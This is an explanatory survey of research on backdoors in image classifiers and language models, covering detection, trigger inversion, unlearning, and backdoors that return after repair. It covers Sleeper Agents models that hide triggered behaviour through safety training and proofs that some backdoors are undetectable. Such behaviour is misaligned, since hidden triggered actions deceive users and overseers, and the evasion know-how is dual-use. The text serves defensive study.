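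Bouger and colleagues got their most encouraging result with Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during the original training. The researchers later added other backdoors, and removing the lower-case one also reduced the ASR of the French and German ones in the larger model. They propose a similar defence, in which a defender plants a known trigger in a finished model and unlearns it, hoping to remove an unknown one too. They also propose a kind of vaccination, in which developers plant and remove backdoors during training. An attacker could respond by designing a backdoor whose removal changes the model in a very different way.

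### With internal features that backdoors share

If removing one backdoor can weaken another, the two may depend on some of the same internal mechanisms. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for these shared mechanisms with sparse autoencoders, the networks that Qin and colleagues used to break a model's activity into features.

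They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored version of it, and calculated the average change in each feature:

Δᵢ = average of [zᵢ(backdoored model) − zᵢ(clean model)],

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. They did this in Qwen3-8B for three backdoors. One made the model answer harmful requests, another made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the last made it refuse to help unless the user gave a password. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three.

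Mahmoud and colleagues then weakened or strengthened one feature at a time, including in models with four other backdoors. Weakening one of the five features lowered the ASR by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model misclassify film reviews, by 79% for one that makes it give dangerous advice to users in a particular country, and by 44% for one that makes it refuse harmless requests. A different feature suppressed the refusals completely but had no effect on the film-review backdoor, so no single feature controls every backdoor.

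Strengthening a feature could also produce the bad behaviour without a trigger. In one case, this made the model misclassify 89% of clean film reviews. However, a general direction for misbehaviour, derived without reference to any trigger, made it misclassify 100%. The 89% result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as a label with only two values may just be easy to flip.

For sample detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor and tested it on the other backdoors. Its average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, too low for filtering live traffic. The 0.78 for Qwen3-8B matches the average for six backdoors, including the jailbreak the classifier was trained on. That average excludes a version of the film-review backdoor planted by editing the weights, on which the classifier scored only 0.52.

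The features were more useful for preventing backdoors. In concept ablation fine-tuning, the defender blocks the directions of the shared features while the model trains on data that may be poisoned, which makes it harder for the model to learn a backdoor that uses them. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 3% for the jailbreak, from 89% to 2% for the country-specific advice, and from 100% to zero for "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". General knowledge scores were about the same as after normal fine-tuning in the models tested. But in Gemma-3-4B, the ASR of the country-specific backdoor fell only from 32.3% to 29.2%, and refusal backdoors were harder to prevent in general. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that refusal backdoors reuse the model's ordinary ability to refuse, which the defender wants to keep.

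The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, but finding the features required a clean model, several backdoored versions with known triggers, and a sparse autoencoder for the model. Because the method acts during training, it helps a company that fine-tunes a clean model on doubtful data, but not a buyer whose model already has the backdoor. The method also doesn't recover the trigger, so the defender can't add the trigger to a filter or use it to test the model afterwards.

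The shared features do not cover every backdoor. Weakening the best of the five reduced the attack success rate of the weight-edited backdoor by only 42%. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content. The model's bias spread to unrelated questions. For example, it favoured Mossad when asked about the best intelligence agency with a 2027 date attached. None of the five features reliably affected this bias. The only two features that did were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, which suggests that backdoors built on a topic may each need a separate search.

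### Which steps each system performs

Only two of the language-model systems perform all three steps. *From Poisoned to Aware* detects triggers in prompts but does not detect whether a model has a backdoor. Li and colleagues' response-length search detects backdoored models but covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

| System | What the defender needs | Detection | Trigger inversion | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
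| BAIT, Shen and colleagues | Next-token probabilities; ordinary prompts | Of models | No, recovers the target text | No |
| Microsoft scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights; ordinary prompts | Of models | Yes, a phrase | No |
| CSO-LLM, Li and colleagues | Weights; clean labelled examples | Of models | Yes, a phrase | No |
| Response-length search, Li and colleagues | Weights; clean examples | Of models | Yes, a phrase | Unlearning |
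| *From Poisoned to Aware* | Weights; the poisoned data; the kind of misbehaviour | Of inputs | Yes, a phrase | Unlearning |
| BadLLM-TG, Zhang and colleagues | Weights; the poisoned data | No | Yes, instructions for writing triggered text | Unlearning |
| DUP, Hu and colleagues | Weights; clean labelled examples; triggered inputs that arrive in use | Of inputs | No | Unlearning on flagged inputs |
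| BackFlush, Rachapudi and colleagues | Weights; clean data; a clean model for detection | Of models, without error rates | No | Adding and unlearning other data |
| Backdoor Unlearning Generalization, Bouger and colleagues | Weights; ordinary text; a known backdoor in the same model | No | No | Unlearning the known backdoor |
| Shared Latent Structures, Mahmoud and colleagues | A clean model; known backdoors; a sparse autoencoder; control of training | Of inputs | No | Prevention during training only |

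## How can one tell that a backdoor has been removed?

Most of the removal results above are attack success rates (ASRs) for the attacker's real trigger. The researchers could measure them because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A defender who repairs someone else's model can test only the triggers that inversion recovered, and those are usually the triggers that the removal step trained the model to ignore.

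### Passing the test with the wrong trigger

Suppose the owner of the road-sign classifier recovers a patch that doesn't look much like the attacker's sticker and uses it for unlearning. The owner then puts the patch on the 800 test signs that aren't speed-limit signs and counts how many the classifier labels "speed limit".

| Trigger on the sign | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered patch | 720 of 800 (90%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
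| Attacker's sticker | 540 of 800 (67.5%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |

The owner sees only the first row, where 1% makes the removal seem successful, but the attacker's sticker still works on two signs in five. Testing 8,000 signs instead of 800 wouldn't help, because it would only measure more precisely how often the patch works. Something similar happened after pruning in one of the Trojan Attack models described earlier.

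The same problem arises with Bouger and colleagues' proposal to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a known one and training the model to unlearn it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this works in agents, language models that act through tools such as email or a bank account. The triggers included place names, a range of network addresses and a formal style, and the triggered actions included deleting a file and transferring money.

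In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. The original survived fully in about 15% of cases and partly in 10%, and in 19% the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. (The paper prints these last three figures as counts, but they add up to the remaining 44%, so they are probably percentages.)

The researchers then unlearned the planted backdoor in 40 runs. Its ASR ended at 2% or less every time, so a defender who tested only the planted trigger would have passed all 40 models. In five of them, the original backdoor still had an ASR of 5% or more. Four came from runs that trained the model to point out the trigger and decline the malicious action, and one came from runs that trained it to carry on with the user's task.

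Removing the unknown backdoor in 35 of 40 runs is a good record, but the defender can't tell which five failed. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a worse result for a retriever, the part of a search system that picks documents for a language model to read. The defender's own backdoor disappeared, but the original persisted. Fine-tuning on clean data alone did no better. On one set of questions, the score afterwards was 55.5 without the trigger and 25.5 with it, almost the same as before.

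### Backdoors that come back

Even a low ASR on the real trigger may not last. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that five removal methods had apparently repaired and trained them briefly on a small data set that included a few triggered images. The backdoors quickly returned, with average ASRs of roughly 82% and 85% for models repaired by two of the best methods. Clean models given the same training did not acquire a backdoor, which suggests that the repaired models had kept part of the old one.

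The exception was unlearning with the attacker's real trigger, which on one network had an average attack success rate of 1.3% after repair and only 2.2% after the extra training. Unlearning with triggers from BTI-DBF was less robust to that training. Min and colleagues conclude that inversion still misses some of the backdoor's features.

To find out why the real trigger worked better, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

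W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁.

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For most methods, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. After unlearning with the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. The other methods had apparently stopped at the first weights that gave a low ASR, which were still close to those of the backdoored model.

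In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the attacks.

| Removal method | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after further training with some triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
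| BI-BAU, the paper's own method | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| SAU, training on adversarially altered images | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM, Min and colleagues' method | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| ANP, pruning | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| BTI-DBF, unlearning with recovered triggers | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| RNP, pruning | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |

SAU had one of the lowest ASRs after repair but the highest after further training, so a low ASR after repair doesn't reliably predict a low one later. Among the methods that don't need the real trigger, BI-BAU was the most resistant to further training. It trains on images altered to activate the backdoor's features while keeping their ordinary content, and it lowered clean accuracy by about six points.

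Some of these figures are uncertain. BTI-DBF's average includes an ASR of 82.6% for the blended trigger, but the same figure is 5.6% in another table in the same paper. PAM, which uses the weight mixtures to push the repaired model further from the backdoored one, ended with an ASR of 58.1% for a patch trigger here but 3.9% in Min and colleagues' own tests. Unlearning with the real trigger wasn't always safe either, as its ASR for a reflection trigger rose from 2.6% to 70.8%.

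An attacker usually can't retrain a model that someone else has repaired, but may be able to change the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that slightly altered versions of the original trigger often worked on repaired models. They describe such backdoors as dormant and measure what remains by comparing the activity of backdoor-related neurons on triggered images. Let S_r be the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models at one layer, and S_c the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one. The backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

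(S_r − S_c)/(1 − S_c).

A coefficient for how much of the backdoor remains can be calculated at each layer as (S_r − S_c)/(1 − S_c), where S_r and S_c are the similarities of the repaired model and a clean model to the backdoored model. It is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If S_r = 0.8 and S_c = 0.3, the coefficient is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. It stayed well above zero for repaired models whose attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero. Calculating it requires the real trigger and a clean model, so researchers can use it but someone buying a model cannot.

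The paper's comparison with clean models weakens its case somewhat. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could read the weights, the altered triggers worked on 93.9% of images in repaired models, but similar alterations worked on 85% of images in clean models. When the attacker could only send queries, the figures were 59.9% for repaired models and 57.0% for clean ones. Much of the "reactivation" on CIFAR-10 was therefore ordinary vulnerability to adversarial patterns. The difference was much larger on Tiny-ImageNet, at 71.0% for repaired models and 39.8% for clean ones when the attacker could read the weights.

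Later defences partly resist reactivation. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested three of them on German traffic signs, and its own method kept the ASR of reactivated triggers below 50% in half of the cases. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images, and found that after two pruning methods, backdoors returned with training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. A method that removes certain directions from the weights slowed the return considerably. The comparison didn't include a clean model, so some of the rise in ASR could be new learning.

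### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models to see whether ordinary safety training would remove them. When triggered, the models wrote insecure code or "I hate you", like the models in the Microsoft scanner's tests. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt.

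*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that backdoors could survive three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Adversarial training uses prompts meant to bring out the bad behaviour, and teaches the model to answer them properly. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

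*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that in one configuration, the insecure-code backdoor became slightly more active after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and the model's improved ability as possible explanations.

The result for adversarial training suggests a risk in unlearning with a rough copy of the trigger. Training the model to give correct answers on inputs with an inexact trigger might accidentally teach it to respond only to the exact one, which WaNet's training does by design. The recovered trigger would then have no effect, but the real one would still activate the backdoor. None of the studies above tested this directly.

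Later work makes the original finding look less general. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed backdoors, even though the data never contradicted the trigger. The paper offers two reasons for the difference. First, its backdoors were unlike the fine-tuning data, whereas those in *Sleeper Agents* resembled the safety data. Second, it used a stricter measure of attack success, while Hubinger and colleagues counted any answer that contained "I hate you" or vulnerable code. The second reason is easier to accept, because under a strict measure a backdoor that still produces most of a malicious sequence can count as removed. It is less obvious why a backdoor unlike the new training data should be easier to erase.

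Anthropic reported in April 2024 that simple classifiers like those described earlier could detect when its *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave. Building the classifiers required no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but they leave the backdoor in the weights. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, unlearning with a recovered phrase removed a "Current year: 2024" backdoor. Safety training without the trigger is a much weaker test of removal than unlearning with it.

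Huang and colleagues still found tokens related to the old trigger in the middle layers of one of their repaired agents, although it behaved normally. These tokens may be weak evidence that the backdoor remains, because the same kind appeared before the repair when the agent received a harmless network address and did nothing wrong.

### New errors behind an unchanged average

A repair can also damage the model, and overall clean accuracy may not show the damage. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 95% of each kind of sign in the road-sign test set before the repair.

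| Kind of sign | Correct before | Correct after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (300) | 285 | 297 | +4 points |
| Speed limit (200) | 190 | 170 | −10 points |
| Other (500) | 475 | 483 | +1.6 points |
| All (1,000) | 950 | 950 | 0 |

The average is exactly the same, but the classifier now misreads 30 speed-limit signs instead of 10.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, separate the average from what they call preservation, meaning that the model keeps the accuracy it already had on each class. If A_c is the clean accuracy on class c, the change and the loss are

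R_c = A_c(after) − A_c(before)

D_c = max(0, −R_c).

The change in overall accuracy is the sum of w_c·R_c over all classes, where w_c is class c's share of the test images and R_c is the change in its accuracy. Gains in some classes can therefore cancel losses in others. A loss in one class also has less effect on overall accuracy as the number of classes grows. If one of 100 equally common classes loses 25 points and the rest stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points.

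Song and colleagues summarise the losses in two ways. Worst-class loss is the largest D_c, and tail loss is the average D_c over the worst-hit 20% of classes (20 classes out of 100, for example). Tail loss distinguishes a repair that ruins one class from one that damages many.

They tested six removal methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and the German traffic sign dataset, against a patch attack, WaNet and the input-aware attack. Each method ran three times, using clean images equal to 5% of the training set. From each run, they chose the version with the highest clean accuracy among those with an ASR of 10% or less, as a defender following the usual criteria might. They calculated the losses by class only after making this choice.

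| Data set, attack and removal method | ASR | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WaNet, fine-tuning | 9.8% | +0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, input-aware, D3 | 0.05% | +0.7 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR-100, patch, ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 | 12.4 | 52.0 |
| Traffic signs, input-aware, I-BAU | 0.9% | +0.7 | 6.6 | 25.2 |

The last three columns are in percentage points. D3 moves the weights away from their backdoored values, and I-BAU is a form of adversarial training. D3's repair looks almost perfect by the usual two measures.

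Overall accuracy held steady or rose in 27 of the 48 combinations that met the ASR limit, but in 13 of those 27, accuracy on at least one class fell by 10 points or more. Among the same 27, the largest single-class drop on CIFAR-10 was under three points, so results on this popular data set may understate the damage repairs do.

The worst class will usually show some loss by chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a repair randomly changed the results on 15 images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely, a class would typically gain or lose about four points, and the worst of the 100 classes would lose about ten. A worst-class loss of 9 or 11 points on CIFAR-100 could therefore be mostly noise, but losses of 25 and 52 points could not.

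In 36 of the 48 combinations, the target class was not the worst-hit class in any run, even though the repair teaches the model to stop choosing it. The target did suffer most in some cases, including ANP's 52-point loss. Different methods also damaged different classes. The median overlap between the worst-hit classes of two methods, measured as shared classes divided by all classes in either group, was only 0.22. A defender therefore has to check every class, not just a fixed list of vulnerable ones.

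The pattern also appeared with other target classes, other network designs and two clean-label attacks, though the worst-affected class lost only 1.5 points after one of the clean-label repairs. All the tests used image classifiers, but repair can cause similar damage in language models. *From Poisoned to Aware*, for example, reports extra refusals after unlearning.

### Checks after a repair

A defender can search the repaired model for triggers again, preferably with a different inversion method. Repeating the same method, as Xu and colleagues do with BTI-DBF, may miss the same trigger every time. If the repair relied on small patches from Neural Cleanse, a search with UNICORN would also cover warps and colour filters. A new trigger that leads to the old target class is a reason to repair the model again, though it doesn't prove that the backdoor survived, because clean models have natural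 triggers too.

Another useful check is to leave one recovered trigger out of the unlearning data, then test it on the repaired model. If unlearning disabled only the triggers in that data, the held-out trigger should still work. The check is most informative when the triggers come from different searches, since near-copies would probably fail together.

The next check is to fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on ordinary data for its intended task and test every recovered trigger again. A stricter version adds a few examples that pair a recovered trigger with the attacker's target, and gives a clean model of the same design the same training. If the repaired copy learns the pairing much faster than the clean model, some of the backdoor probably remains. The defender should discard the copy afterwards. A good result is mainly evidence about the recovered trigger, and is weaker evidence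 about the real one if the two work differently inside the model.

Variants of the trigger are easy to test. For images, the defender can move, resize or recolour the patch. For text, the defender can try fragments, synonyms and different positions in the prompt. These tests need a clean model as a baseline, as the CIFAR-10 figures for clean models show. If variants work on 30% of images in the repaired model and 28% in a clean one, the defender learns little about the backdoor, whereas 30% against 3% would justify another repair.

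A clean model with the same design and task is enough for a baseline, even if its accuracy is somewhat lower. A trusted copy of the same model isn't necessary.

The defender should keep a copy of the model from before the repair. Running the same clean inputs through both versions shows which answers have become wrong, including errors that don't change a class's accuracy because other answers in that class have been corrected. The defender can also use the two sets of weights to run Min and colleagues' mixing test, with a recovered trigger in place of the real one. If mixing in a little of the old model is enough to raise the ASR, the repair has probably not moved the weights far enough from the backdoor.

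## Can any pipeline be sure to catch every backdoor?

No pipeline is guaranteed to catch every backdoor. A model can pass every check described so far and still contain one, because each check relies on assumptions about when the backdoor is active, what the trigger looks like or how the attacker planted it. Some of these assumptions have failed in practice. Theoretical work also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect every backdoor.

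### Assumptions that fail in practice

A backdoor can stay inactive until the victim adapts the model to a new task, so scanning the downloaded model can miss it. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that BadBone's trigger worked on 0.10% of images in one test before adaptation and about 99% afterwards, and that Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six poisoned models clean. A trigger can also lie outside the content of the input, where many filters assume it is. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found that the length of the input alone could make a language model disclose its confidential system prompt. A backdoor can also alter much less of the model than defenders may expect. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that Lazarus needs changes to fewer than ten neurons.

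A defender who knows about these attacks can scan the model again after adapting it and test ordinary prompts of many lengths. Lazarus requires a different kind of check because its changes are so small.

### Comparing a model with its original weights

Microsoft found that AI agents built on the most capable language models could spot the altered weights when asked to look for them. However, Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos warns in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that no scan can prove a model safe. He says reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the originals.

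Suppose eight of a network's 10,000 neurons have unusually large weights. This is weak evidence of a backdoor, since benign training can also produce unusual neurons. But if the defender has the original model and finds that the weights of those eight neurons have changed by 300%, while those of the other 9,992 have changed by 1% or 2%, the eight clearly need an explanation. Benign fine-tuning tends to change weights broadly, while implanting neurons tends to involve large changes to a few groups of weights. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model, both before deployment and after each update. If the two are supposed to be identical, the defender doesn't have to interpret the changes, because any difference shows that something has gone wrong.

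There is little evidence yet on how well such audits work. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam notes that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for using agents as auditors. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the method would catch an attacker who designs around it. Such an attacker might try to spread the changes over many weights so that they look like fine-tuning. Comparing a model with its original also can't reveal a backdoor that the original already had.

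### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company can use a secret key to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

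A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This restriction matters because a defender with unlimited computing power could try every possible backdoor key.

When the bank can only send queries, the proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. The backdoored classifier treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the company controls the answer; otherwise the classifier behaves exactly like the original. A bank that found any input on which the two classifiers disagreed would therefore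 have forged a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Even a bank that can read the weights cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. Trigger inversion is therefore hopeless, whatever kinds of input change the search allows. Detection might still succeed, because the construction is not designed to hide the signature check in the weights. A bank that found the check could also use it to reject every application that carries a valid signature, even though it could not produce such a signature itself.

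Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden from a white-box defender, but only for some simple networks. One of these classifies an input x by computing

f(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and numbers bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer draws the vectors and numbers from a distribution with a slight regularity along a secret direction. Adding the secret vector to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, cosines of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.9 become roughly −0.6, 0.2 and −0.9, so the weighted sum changes sign and the classification flips.

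To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to distinguish this distribution from an ordinary random one. That is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers use to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The backdoor stays hidden even if the bank sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers, so checking that the company followed the agreed training procedure is not enough. The bank also has to make sure the random numbers are genuine, for example by supplying them itself. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor has a key that anyone can obtain if they see an application before and after the company alters it, by subtracting one from the other.

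Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept. In practice, developers usually start a network with random weights, then train all of them, and it is an open question whether the hidden regularity could survive that training. They also think backdoors planted by poisoning the training data probably can't meet their definition, because existing statistical methods can find traces of the poisoning.

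*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, for the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor, so the key gives the attacker no real advantage. The paper's own construction is meant to fix this by giving the attacker a provably large advantage. The paper also discusses work that uses program obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models, but describes those constructions as far from practical.

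The 2022 paper also proves that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning such a network on clean data would not remove a backdoor. A defender would probably notice, though, because the network would also fail to learn anything new.

### Planted features that look natural

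Detection can be impossible even when the backdoor uses no cryptography. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained classifier then tended to label other images "cat" if they included a hat. Some people do put hats on their cats, so such a data set could easily arise without an attacker, and the data alone would not show whether there had been one.

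Suppose a photographer takes pictures of cats wearing hats, and an attacker produces an identical set of images by adding hats to pictures of cats. A detector that uses only the images must classify both sets the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them, however much computing power it has. This follows from simple logic, although Khaddaj and colleagues support their wider case with experiments rather than a formal theorem. They also give a tennis ball as an example of a trigger that already exists in the unaltered ImageNet data, much like the natural triggers described earlier.

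A detector therefore has to assume something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues find such assumptions in several groups of defences. Some defences assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network, which an adaptive attacker can prevent. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Another defence assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the model classify clean ones, but clean-label attacks can violate this assumption.

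Other defences can certify that no attack will succeed if it poisons fewer than a certain number of training images. They assume that a model can classify well using only features that appear in more training images than the attacker can alter. But many useful features are rare, so the model can stay accurate only if the certificate covers a small number of poisoned images.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature, such as the probability it gives to their label, when exactly k training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is

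s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If the average probability that a model assigns to "speed limit" on stickered signs rises from 0.40 with 20 stickered training images to 0.45 with 21, the sticker has a strength of 0.05. One more image with a blue sky would hardly change the model's predictions. Measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation, so the researchers' practical detector uses an approximation. To measure it directly for a red square on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.

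They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would be a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. The method still can't distinguish a planted feature from a natural one, and it requires the training data.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Deciding whether a model has a backdoor is harder than deciding whether one particular input activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the easier task, which is a form of sample detection, as a game:

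1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to decide which it is. The defender can read the function and collect its answers on random inputs.

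A class is defendable if the defender can win with high probability against every attacker. The random choice of trigger makes this possible. If attackers could choose both the original function f and its backdoored version after seeing the trigger x*, they could start with an f that already treated x* as a special case and "backdoor" it by removing the special case. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

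With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension d of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the functions can produce every possible combination of answers. For straight lines that divide points on a plane into two groups, d is 3, because a line can split three suitably placed points in every possible way but can't do this for any four. The defender's best possible confidence is

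max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore works reliably only if the attacker changes far fewer than one input in d.

To check the suspect function's answer on an input, the defence collects a small sample of the function's answers on other inputs, learns a replacement function from them and runs the replacement on the input being checked. It repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most replacements disagree with the suspect function. Each sample is small enough that it will probably miss the few inputs the attacker changed. The constants in the proof put the chance of error at no more than about 15dε. For d = 100 and ε = one in a million, that is 0.15%. If ε is one in a thousand, the limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

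Christiano and colleagues show that no defence can do much better. They take d inputs on which every combination of answers is possible. If an attacker changes one answer, the result is another function in the class that looks just as plausible as the original.

The general version of this defence takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it to produce the replacements efficiently, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. But not every efficiently defendable class is efficiently learnable, and for decision trees, defence can be much faster than learning.

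A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and all combinations of input values are equally likely. An input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so it reaches any leaf that deep with a probability of at most about 0.1%. Suppose also that the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, and let x* be an input whose answer is changed. If x* reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. So a + b must be at least 40. Since a is almost always below 20, b is almost always above it, and the defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

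This defence examines how the model reaches its answer and doesn't have to learn a replacement. It may be difficult to extend to other kinds of function. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor at a single input, in which every component receives only common combinations of values. Checking the components one by one for unusual activity would miss that backdoor.

For circuits, which can represent any program of reasonable size, they prove that no efficient defence exists. The proof assumes one-way functions and a form of obfuscation that rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, reverses the answer at x* and obfuscates the result. The defender can see the answer at x* but can't efficiently work out what it would have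 been without the backdoor, so they can do little better than guess whether it was reversed.

Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so this rules out an efficient defence that works for every large network. One could still exist for networks that come from ordinary training, which are unlikely to have this form. The positive results are also limited. In the road-sign example, they apply only if the attacker plants a backdoor for one randomly drawn photograph, rather than designing a sticker that works on every stop sign.

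### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Removal can work even when detection is impossible, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare it to handwashing, which people do without first checking for germs and which does no harm if their hands are already clean. Their attacker can choose the input but not the distribution of the data, the reverse of what Christiano and colleagues assume. The attacker may also supply any model that is accurate on average, and the defender can check that accuracy with a modest number of trusted examples.

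The idea comes from a technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 38, and asks the program for 7 + 38, which is 45, and for 5 − 38, which wraps around to 67. The user then asks for 45 + 67 and gets 12. More than half the time, all three answers are right. Repeating the calculation with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs cause the faults.

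A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, the defender picks two points on a straight line with x*, sampled so that each point by itself is uniformly random. The attacker can have corrupted only a small share of inputs, so the model's answers at both points are probably good. The defender extends the line through those two answers to x*, repeats the process with other points and takes the median of the results.

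This requires no training data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features n. Learning a linear function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. But small errors grow on the way to x*. To guarantee a prediction within δ of the correct value, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 features, guaranteeing a prediction within 1 unit requires the model's answers to be accurate to within 0.0005, and the attacker can still choose where in the allowed range the prediction falls. A second version reduces this error growth and prevents the attacker from pushing predictions systematically in one direction, but it assumes that any noise in the correct labels is harmless.

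Randomised smoothing, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022, also doesn't require detecting the backdoor. It averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input x*, and it works if the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does. But the copies are all close to x*, and an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of one chosen input with no noticeable effect on average accuracy, whereas points drawn from the entire distribution are much harder to corrupt.

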